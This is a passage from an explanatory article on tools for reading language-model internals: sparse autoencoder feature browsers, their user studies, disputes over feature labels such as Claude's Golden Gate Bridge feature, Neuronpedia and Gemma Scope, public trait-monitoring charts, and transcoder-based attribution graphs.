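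A model can also represent a concept without a feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by activating one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. A search for "New York City" might then find nothing. A search might also fail because the concept is in another layer, is in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, or has a badly labeled feature. In OpenAI's viewer, the feature might be among the 99.6% that the company left out. To find out whether a model has information about something, it is usually better to prompt it with a question, as the researchers did with the boroughs.

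### ConceptViz and its user study

Researchers have also tried to combine these search methods in a single tool, ConceptViz. It covers 26 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, one for each layer of a small Gemma 2 model. After a label search, it recommends the layers that supply the most features to the top 10, 100 and 1,000 results. Users then pick a feature from the map, read its examples, test it on their own text and steer the model with it.

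To help users catch bad labels, ConceptViz plots each example passage by how strongly it activates the feature and how similar it is in meaning to the label. If the label is good, the passages should lie roughly along a diagonal. In one of two expert demonstrations, the user opened a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics" and noticed a passage with high activation but low similarity, which used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant" but also to its botanical meaning, a distinction the label alone wouldn't have revealed. Raising the feature made the model write more about plants, but this steering test was less informative because the prompt was already about a beautiful garden.

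In the other demonstration, the user compared two features related to superheroes. One was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or the Chinese hero Sun Wukong. The user concluded that this feature represented characters from entertainment franchises and that the other represented heroes in general. If so, the other feature should be active on Hercules, but the tests described for it used only superheroes.

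Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. Their average ratings of the tool's parts and its overall usability ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. One participant complained that the map sometimes mixed relevant and irrelevant features, and that steering could take several attempts to produce anything useful.

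These ratings show that the students liked the tool. Li and colleagues don't report how many chose a suitable feature, or how the students would have done with an ordinary browser. One participant thought that enthusiasts without research experience could benefit too, but the researchers acknowledge that the study included none.

### Finding features behind a classifier's errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) introduced SAEfarer, a program for studying models that sort text into categories, such as one that labels news articles as world news, sports, business, or science and technology. Users start from a model's mistakes instead of a concept. For each feature, the program counts how the model classified all the articles in which the feature is active on at least one token. Users can then find, for example, the features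 with the largest share of technology articles that the model mistook for business.

This ranking highlights features with some connection to a practical problem, but the connection may not be causal. A feature could be common in misclassified articles even if something else makes those articles hard to classify. The ranking also ignores how strongly a feature activates. One feature activated most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general, but the ranking counts both kinds of article equally.

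Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. After some training and practice questions, each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with a dictionary of 6,144 features. The students found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. As with ConceptViz, the results don't show how accurate the students' conclusions were.

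Participants often wanted to read the whole article an excerpt came from, because they couldn't tell from a few words whether the model had made a mistake or the article's official category was wrong. When they copied an excerpt into the test box, the feature's activations sometimes changed, because words outside the excerpt had affected them. Most wanted to see every feature active on a given text, as Anthropic's 2023 browser had allowed for 25 passages, and three wanted to search for features by token. Some found features that made no sense or that they couldn't activate as expected. One participant liked the tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

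## How the layout of a feature page shapes what readers conclude

After finding a promising feature through search, readers have to decide whether its label is right, and their decision depends heavily on which of the feature's activations the page displays. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which became famous through a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge, is a useful example because its page looks so convincing.

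### The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues introduce the feature with five excerpts from the twenty texts that activate it most strongly. All five name the bridge. One mentions the huge park next to it, and in another, travellers hope to see it before sunset.

The researchers also checked weaker activations. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations against its description:

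- 3 if the feature cleanly identifies the text that activates it
- 2 if it is only loosely related to the highlighted text, or relates to something nearby
- 1 if it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text
- 0 if it is completely irrelevant to the whole passage

The strongest activations all fitted the description well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. Weak activations included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

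*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* draws a harsher conclusion from the same ratings. The critic argues that Claude judged the feature irrelevant to the median text on which it is active, and that the label fits only very strong activations, which the critic estimated by eye to be less than 10% of the total. The critic also objects that Anthropic favoured strong activations. It named the feature after them, printed them first, and took weaker examples from equal-width intervals of activation strength, which underrepresents the weakest. It also steered the model with the feature set to ten times its maximum rather than a tenth of it.

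Templeton and colleagues had noticed the pattern and were not too concerned about it. They argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. When the feature was set to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge, which is consistent with the feature's label.

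Scaling Monosemanticity gives several possible reasons for the weak activations of its Golden Gate Bridge feature, and a reader should respond to each differently. If the model uses a weak activation to represent a low probability that the bridge is relevant, the label is right. If other features with similar directions are interfering, the reader can ignore the weak examples. But the label may also be slightly wrong, and then the weak examples are the best clue to a better one. For instance, a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" activates strongly on trains, tunnels, ferries and even wormholes. It activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, so it may represent something more general about getting through or across things.

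One reply to the critique is to weight each active token by the strength of its activation. The weighted specificity is the sum of the activations on text about the bridge, divided by the sum of all the feature's activations. In an invented example, the feature is active on 1,000 tokens. 80 of them are in text about the bridge, with an average activation of 8, and the other 920 are in text about something else, with an average of 0.5. The label then fits 8% of the active tokens, but the weighted specificity is 640 / (640 + 460), or about 58%.

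Which number matters depends on how someone will use the feature. For steering, the strong activations matter most, and the label describes those well. But the critic imagines a safety system that shuts down an AI whenever its "code error" feature is active. This system would raise many false alarms, and a higher threshold would reduce them but miss some real errors. The same problem affects anyone who reads a list of the features active on a text. If the list includes "Golden Gate Bridge" at 5% of its maximum, the text is probably about something else. The critic has the better argument about such lists, because readers can't tell this from the label alone.

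### A perfect page for a poor label

The ratings above measure specificity (how many activations fit the label), not sensitivity (how many fitting texts activate the feature). Both can be low when every example on the page is perfect. Suppose a feature has the label "lighthouses" and we sort 100,000 passages by hand:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| About lighthouses | 300 | 1,700 |
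| About something else | 700 | 97,300 |

The feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which 300 are about lighthouses, so its specificity is 30%. Those 300 are among 2,000 passages about lighthouses, so its sensitivity is 15%. If the twenty strongest activations are all on passages about lighthouses, a page that shows only those will make the label look certain.

If the page showed twenty random passages from the left-hand column, only about six would be about lighthouses, and most readers would notice. But no selection from that column would include the 1,700 passages about lighthouses on which the feature is inactive.

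A feature can seem to have low sensitivity because its label is too broad. Perhaps the 300 passages are all about lighthouses as tourist sights, and the feature is reliably active on those. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent something more specific than their displays reveal, and they found sensitivity hard to measure rigorously. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. In every case, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

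The Wikipedia check is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the English name, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as central a mention of the bridge as there is. The critique proposes the harder test of searching a large body of text for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and measuring how often the feature is active on it. (It calls this a test of specificity, but by the definitions above it measures sensitivity.) Anthropic told the public that the feature was "sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", but the Wikipedia check supports this only for prominent mentions.

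### Measuring sensitivity without a label

If a feature is inactive on a text that fits its label, either the feature or the label could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by not using labels at all. For each feature, they took these steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 excerpts that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest examples and five come from the rest of the range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.
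2. Give the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the original model on the new texts and count how many activate the feature.

A feature's sensitivity score is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The researchers applied the method to a dictionary of about one million features for a small Gemma 2 model, and most of the features they could test scored well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels predicted activations with at least 90% accuracy, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had one of 0.2 or less.

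With only ten texts per feature, luck could explain some of the 82. A feature that is active on 70% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 times, so luck is a less likely explanation for the 23 worst cases.

GPT-4.1-mini might also have misunderstood the excerpts. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, and said the same of 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated. The annotators included at least one of the researchers, and the groups were small, but the first two rates differed by only four percentage points. Much like readers of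 a feature page, the annotators studied examples that activate a feature, and they then accepted most of the new texts on which it was inactive.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a narrower one is active instead. For example, a mathematics feature might be inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature, and a reader would not be able to tell this from the mathematics feature's page.

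The averages leave out a large part of each dictionary because the researchers excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 excerpts or were often inactive when an excerpt was cut short. In the million-feature dictionaries, this removed 79% of the sampled features. The results therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, and the sensitivity of the others could be quite different.

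### Readable features from untrained networks

Specificity and sensitivity describe how well a label fits, but a label can fit perfectly and reveal nothing the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues found that features from a small model with shuffled weights could score higher than features from the original model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of control to Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes.

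In one study, researchers replaced models' weights with random numbers, which removes everything learned in training, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, the features' labels scored about as well as those for trained models, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activations about as accurately.

Even an untrained model turns each token into its own list of numbers, which starts out the same every time the token appears. Random layers mix these numbers, but much of the difference between tokens survives. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a direction for the word "Tuesday". The feature's page would have twenty perfect examples and an accurate label, although the model has no learned information about days of the week.

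A 2025 version of the study was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised version, for a 2026 conference, has a title about the metrics instead, which suits the evidence better. The researchers found that features from trained models were more complex and abstract than those from randomly initialized ones, especially in later layers, and they don't claim that trained models' features are meaningless. Average scores often failed to capture this added complexity, but a preliminary measure of how varied a feature's active tokens are did detect a difference.

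A page is therefore better evidence of learning if its examples share a meaning but few words. The Golden Gate Bridge page meets this standard, because an untrained network has had no chance to learn that the bridge's Korean and Greek names refer to the same thing, or that photographs can show it. If every highlighted token on a page is "Tuesday", a reader would need evidence of the feature's effect on the output before drawing any conclusion about the model.

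Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted the autoencoder. They gave each feature a random direction and kept it close to that direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. An OpenAI model labeled 200 features, then used the labels to predict which passages would activate each feature. Its accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary features and 0.87 or 0.88 for the restricted ones (the paper gives both figures). Labels for restricted features included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look normal in any feature browser.

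The restricted features were not really random, though. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that training prefers. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active and therefore which examples appear on its page, was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. These results are stronger evidence that the scores are unreliable than that random features are as good as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not sparse autoencoders in general.

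The scoring was also generous, because half of each feature's test passages activated it. Suppose a label is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive passages, and the feature is active on one ordinary passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would pick out 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the passages it picked out would activate the feature. A reader who sees a score of 90 next to the label could easily expect a much higher share.

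In the same paper, the researchers trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each token as OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary does, recovered 43%. A browser built on a dictionary like these could have thousands of pages for features that don't match anything the network uses, and its pages for common features would be the most trustworthy.

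### Choosing and colouring the examples

Borowski and colleagues measured how the choice of examples affects readers of image galleries, but they asked only about images from the extremes of a channel's range, so we can't conclude from their results whether random examples would help people notice when a label fits only strong activations. For text, the case for random examples rests mainly on arguments like the lighthouse one above.

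Colour affects how strong an activation looks. Templeton and colleagues use a scale from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. If a feature's maximum is 10, a token with an activation of 0.5 gets 5% of the full colour and is easy to overlook. If the page scaled colours separately for each passage, the same token could be bright orange and look as important as the feature's strongest example. Both problems are inferred from how the scales work rather than measured in readers. Printing the activation as a number would avoid them but make the page slower to scan.

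### Context and dataset

Tian and colleagues cut their excerpts to ten tokens on either side of the active token and found that many features no longer activated on their own examples. Readers of such an excerpt can't see what the feature was responding to and may attribute the activation to the highlighted word. The doctoral students who tried SAEfarer often asked for the whole article. These findings show that features depend on context and that some readers want more of it, but not that longer excerpts lead to better conclusions.

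The choice of dataset can change what readers conclude, at least for sentences and an older model. Annotators saw different patterns in the same BERT neuron when its top examples came from different datasets. The data used to train a dictionary also affects which features get a page. In a reply to the critique, a researcher reports training a sparse autoencoder only on chess data and getting only chess features. Someone who browsed that dictionary might think the model had no other features.

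### Labels and front pages

Many pages put the label above the examples, so visitors read the examples with an interpretation already in mind. They then probably look for whatever fits it. With a label like "references to specific places", for instance, they may not notice that every passage makes a comparison. Indirect evidence for this comes from a language model. When Tian and colleagues added machine-written labels to the excerpts they gave the model in early experiments, the texts it wrote became less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. People may not react the same way. An experiment could easily test this by showing the same examples to two groups, one with the label and one without.

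The features on a browser's front page influence what visitors expect from the rest. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, and warn that these four are not representative. Their feature catalogue also includes 1,000 random features from each dictionary. They also compared random features with random neurons and found that the features' activations were easier to explain and more specific on average. Borowski and colleagues found that hand-picking had a small effect for image networks, but it is uncertain whether this holds for text features.

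A curated list of features can mislead even an expert. The critic compared Anthropic's published lists of safety-related features, could match only 7 of 22 features from the smallest dictionary with features from the largest, and concluded that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the lists might not be exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. The critic's conclusion could still be right, but the published lists can't show whether it is, because they may leave out features that are in the dictionary.

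### What would expose a wrong label

Readers need random examples from all of a feature's activations to notice that its label fits too few of them. Twenty examples would almost always be enough to expose the lighthouse label, which fits 30% of its feature's activations. But if a label fits 90%, all twenty examples will fit it 12% of the time, so the page should offer more on request. It should also give the share of activations at each strength, as the critic proposed, and ideally how well the label fits at each strength. A reader of the Golden Gate Bridge page would then know how strong an activation has to be before the text is likely to be about the bridge.

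To notice that a feature is inactive on some texts that fit its label, readers need to see passages that fit the label, whether or not the feature is active on them. If a feature is active on 86% of fitting texts, there is a 22% chance that it will be active on all of ten randomly chosen ones, and a 1% chance that it will be active on all of thirty. Searching for the label's words would find some of these passages but miss those that express the idea differently.

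A language model could help by writing two sets of more varied passages, one based on the label alone and one based on the feature's examples alone. If the feature is active on the second set but not the first, the label is probably wrong or too broad. If it is often inactive on both, the feature is probably unreliable. Near misses would also be useful, such as passages about other suspension bridges or Alcatraz. Without them, a label can look right simply because nothing on the page comes close to contradicting it.

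A feature page could hide the label until visitors have made their own guess, let them open the full text of each example, and include examples from a second dataset. It could link to control pages from an untrained network, so that visitors see how meaningful a page can look when the model has learned nothing. It could also report the effect of ablating the feature, which would show whether the model uses it.

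None of this would help with a label as broad as "terms related to food", because hardly any example could count against it. The label would have to be precise enough for a reader to say which passages should not activate the feature.

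## Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope and viewers for the public

Testing a label on new text requires running the model, and most readers of a feature page have neither the hardware nor the software to do that. Neuronpedia runs many open models for them and hosts newer viewers that show what is happening inside a model during a chat. Some of these tools are simple enough for people with no training in the field, but researchers have only begun to measure what such people learn from them.

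### From game to library

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation, which the site scored with OpenAI's 2023 method. During a test period they wrote over 3,000 explanations, and more than half scored higher than GPT-4's. The total later passed 10,000, and about half scored higher than GPT-4's.

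The figures suggest that players and GPT-4 explained neurons about equally well, since two equally good explainers would each win about half the time. They don't measure how often the players' explanations were right, because the scores depended on a language model's predictions. Lin noticed that the scores often didn't reflect context. If a neuron was active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than the better one, "cat with a color before it".

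In early 2024, Lin closed the game, which he thought served only one narrow research question. With guidance from Joseph Bloom, who had trained the dictionary containing the Star Wars feature, he turned the site into a host for other people's dictionaries. He made the code and data public on 31 March 2025. By then the site held 11 models, over 60 million features and similar units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model, which helps researchers who aren't allowed to share their models.

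The collection has since grown to more than five terabytes. According to Neuronpedia, it includes over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models, as well as attribution graphs and a large set of single neurons. Neuronpedia's home page lists recent models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, whose makers keep the weights private. Visitors can therefore study many capable models, but usually not the chatbot they normally use.

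### What hosting changes

A researcher who wants to test a feature on their own computer must first load the model. A model with 27 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card (GPU) can hold. With hosted inference, the researcher types a sentence into a web page and Neuronpedia runs the model on its own GPUs. Neuronpedia saves the result, so a colleague who opens the same link doesn't have to wait about ten more seconds for a new run.

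Each neuron in OpenAI Microscope already had its own web address. A Neuronpedia link can also open a test that shows the text someone tried and the activations it produced. A reader who doubts a claim in an article can open the link, change a word and run the test again.

Programs can use the same services through the site's API instead of the web page. In one of Neuronpedia's examples, a program sends the unfinished sentence "The most iconic structure on Earth is", the number of a feature in a Gemma 2 model and a steering strength of 38.5. It receives two continuations, one with steering and one without. The request also includes a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so other people can repeat the experiment.

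Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour. At that rate, steering once with each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take 68 hours, so the service is better suited to testing a few chosen features than to surveying a whole dictionary. For large surveys, Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads of the labels and activations of some dictionaries.

Researchers who rely on a host can only run what it supports. Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries that Alibaba made for its Qwen models, has pages on Neuronpedia, but Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* says that inference is not enabled for it. Visitors can read its labels and examples, but to search it with their own text, they must either run the model themselves or ask the Neuronpedia team to enable inference.

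### Gemma Scope

Unlike Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, Gemma 2 is a model that anyone can download and experiment on. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for it. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
| Sizes (number of weights) | 2 billion and 9 billion, with partial coverage of 27 billion | 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion |
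| Layers | all layers of the two smaller models, selected layers of the largest | all layers of every model |
| Chat versions | 9 billion only | every size |
| Main contents | sparse autoencoders | sparse autoencoders, transcoders and tools that span several layers |

A transcoder uses features to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Tools that span several layers can treat a concept as one feature even if the model builds it up gradually. Most of the first collection covered base models, which simply continue a text. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot refuses a request or flatters a user needs features from the chat version.

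Few research groups could have made such a collection themselves. Google DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2 and trained over a trillion weights. Individual pages also draw on more text. Feature 141630 in layer 16 of the largest chat model is labeled "the concept of drift", and its Neuronpedia page draws on 238,145 texts of 512 tokens each. This is about 122 million tokens, roughly 39 times as many as for the Star Wars feature, so even a rare feature can have plenty of examples. However, the texts come from collections of chatbot conversations, and a feature for legal contracts might look different on a page that drew on contracts.

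Other researchers have built on both collections. ConceptViz, SAE Semantic Explorer and the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues all used dictionaries for the smallest Gemma 2 model. BlueDot's *Persona Explorer* used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 65,000 features to compare the roles a chatbot can play. Its developer found that helpful, assistant-like roles and theatrical ones lay towards opposite ends of one direction. Anthropic researchers had already reported this pattern without using a dictionary.

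This popularity doesn't show how good the features are. Google DeepMind calls Gemma Scope 2 the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, to its knowledge, but the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had already deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

### Viewers that run beside a conversation

In a catalogue, visitors choose a unit and see which texts activate it. Other viewers start with a conversation and show which units in the model are active during it.

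In September 2024, the company Goodfire released a chat window for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, that also listed features affecting the model's replies. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the program chose them. For a token in the reply, it estimated how much each feature had raised that token's logit compared with the average logit. This comparison removes features that raise every logit equally and so don't change the probabilities. The program then added up each feature's effects over all positions in the text and listed the features with the highest totals. Users could raise or lower these features and see how the reply changed.

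Goodfire's staff found from using it that some features were easy to steer, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Raising one feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often meant lowering several, because the dictionary contained near-duplicates. The labels were least reliable for many of the most influential features. These features were often active on punctuation or on special markers in the chat, and Claude, which wrote the labels, described the punctuation instead of the information the feature carried.

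Goodfire had retired the preview by February 2026. In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also released a chat viewer called Monitor, which lists neurons instead of dictionary features.

Some later viewers don't list units. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) shows two chats with Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with a scale between them from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* explains that the scale measures activity along one direction, which the researchers associate with helpful, professional characters. One chat uses the ordinary model, and the other limits how far the activations can move away from the assistant end. Users can try prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy or tax fraud and compare the replies.

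The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, shows a ranked list of words. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out steps, and the lens ranked "spiders" first, although the word was not in the question. Users can also swap one concept for another. If they replaced spiders with ants and the answer changed from eight to six, this would be good evidence that the model uses the concept to reach its answer. Lin and Chanin found it easy to push smaller models too far with such swaps.

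The method improves on the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's output weights to a middle layer as if it were the last one. Researchers have to fit the new lens once for each model, but using it then takes little compute. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* welcomes the method but cautions that it shows which concepts are present, not how the model computes them. In the spider example, the list doesn't show how the model got from webs to spiders.

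A natural language autoencoder uses whole sentences in place of a sparse autoencoder's list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, describes the activations at a token, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from this description. In Neuronpedia's demo, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), users can chat freely or load a scenario on a subject such as deception or planning, then select tokens to read their descriptions. Lin and Chanin also tried a version for a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. It worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but they couldn't get it to reveal the model planning a poem.

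These displays save users from searching for a unit and reading twenty passages about it, but they also remove an easy way to check the result. On a feature page, users can compare a label with the examples next to it, which may contradict it. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder describes one moment in one conversation, and some of its details may be plausible additions that the reconstructor doesn't need. To test the sentence, users would have to change the prompt or steer the model, then check the description against the result. The Neuronpedia home page says the tool can "Translate a Model's Internal Thoughts Into Text", which gives newcomers little reason to run such tests.

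### Golden Gate Claude and other anecdotes

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives examples. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

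Visitors to Golden Gate Claude could see how the model behaved, but not its activations or the examples behind the feature. They couldn't have told from the replies alone whether Anthropic had changed a feature or instructed the model to keep mentioning the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had changed the feature, and its paper supports this. The company said it wanted people to see the impact its research could have, but it didn't report measuring what they learned.

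For hobbyists and other curious readers, too, there are only anecdotes. One is the popular article whose author worked out from a list of promoted tokens that a "God" feature also covered the start of "Godzilla". *The Story So Far*, a later article on the same blog, describes the excitement about that feature but calls the mood of 2024 and 2025 "confused and miserable". An engineer has also described using the Jacobian lens to find out why a math-heavy prompt was failing. People are more likely to write such accounts when they have found something interesting, so the accounts don't show how many visitors came away with a mistaken idea or learned nothing.

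### Experiments with the public

Two experiments at the MIT Media Lab provide better evidence, although neither used a feature browser. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) recruited people online, 80 according to the published version, to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some participants saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, predicted from the model's activations. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, when their judgments were compared with the activation scores. The chart made people trust the chatbot more but didn't change how they revised their instructions. This combination is worrying because a chart that looks scientific can make people trust a chatbot whether or not it deserves it.

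The second experiment tested whether a chart could make people's judgments more accurate. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 American adults chat with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found a direction for each of six traits by subtracting the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from its average activations when it showed the trait. The score for a trait is

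*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

where **a** is the list of activations at the end of the user's message and **v** is the trait's direction. If **v** were (3, 4) and **a** were (5, 0), for example, the score would be 15 / 25, or 0.6. The program then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

Each participant had two ten-minute chats and rated the chatbot's traits before and after each one. Nobody saw a chart in the first chat. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ratings typically differed from the scores by 0.6 to 0.7, and the gap was larger after the chat than before it. Either people are poor judges of a chatbot's traits, or the scores measure something other than what people notice in its replies.

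For the second chat, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three displays:

- a list of the traits with definitions
- a chart of the scores at the start of the chat, which never changed
- a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and alerts about the largest shifts

People who saw either chart gave ratings closer to the scores than people who saw only the list. The effect was modest (0.36 standard deviations), so a random person with a chart would do better than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The changing chart was better than the fixed one on the main measure (*p* = 0.037), but not on the secondary ones. Only people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour.

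The main problem is that the researchers judged accuracy by the same scores that the charts displayed, so participants could have done better just by reading the chart. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to rate the whole conversation and so couldn't copy a single value. But the changing chart showed each trait's history, so a user could estimate the average by eye.

One participant ignored the changing chart because they could judge the replies for themselves. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy, but the chart's empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers treat this as a large error by the participant, although the score could also have been wrong. In their tests, the scores closely followed how much of a trait, such as empathy, the model's instructions called for. These tests show that the scores can detect an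 instruction to be cold, but not that they are right when a reply seems warm and nobody gave such an instruction. Having independent readers rate the same conversations would show whether the chart brings users closer to other people's judgments or only to its own scores.

Neuronpedia now hosts the MIT Media Lab's "Drift Calibrator", which appears to be a version of this interface. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* dates the tool's announcement to 15 October 2026.

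Neither experiment tested whether lay people can use an ordinary feature page. The students who tried ConceptViz for Li and colleagues and those who tried SAEfarer all had relevant research experience. The closest evidence comes from the galleries of image networks, where people who knew nothing about such networks predicted activations as well as people who knew about them. A similar experiment could test whether this is also true of text features.

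## How an attribution-graph explorer works

A page for a feature about Texas can show which texts activate it and which words it promotes, but not why it is active on a question about Dallas or whether the model uses it to answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to investigate these questions with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. It also published the interactive explorer its researchers use to read the graphs.

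### What unit pages leave out

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that the features of one dictionary can't explain an answer, because some of the features active on a prompt have no effect on the output, and those that do are often in several layers. Templeton and colleagues had already run into both problems when they ranked features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

To explain one answer, we need the connections between units that mattered on that prompt. OpenAI's GPT-2 viewer covered every layer and listed each neuron's connections, but it derived them from the weights alone, and such connections may never matter in practice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined connections of this kind between features in an 18-layer research model. Even among the strongest one in a million positive connections, a significant proportion joined features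 that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

The effect of one feature on another is hard to calculate because the signal between them passes through neurons with an activation function, so the effect depends on everything else that is active. Transcoders avoid this problem.

### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

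Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what comes out of an MLP from what goes in, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models trained on biological data, gives the training loss as

*L* = ‖**ŷ** − MLP(**x**)‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where **x** is the MLP's input, **ŷ** is the transcoder's prediction and each *f* is a feature's activation. The only difference from the sparse autoencoder's loss is the target.

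An active transcoder feature adds a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer reads the stream through its encoder weights. The earlier feature's direct effect on the later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this to trace chains of features. Its program extended a set of paths one step at a time, keeping the strongest at each step, and then merged them into a graph.

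Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer *l* is therefore a sum over all layers up to *l*:

**ŷ**(*l*) = *D*(1→*l*) **f**(1) + *D*(2→*l*) **f**(2) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*) **f**(*l*)

Here **f**(1) lists the feature activations at layer 1, and *D*(1→*l*) contains the directions that those features write at layer *l*.

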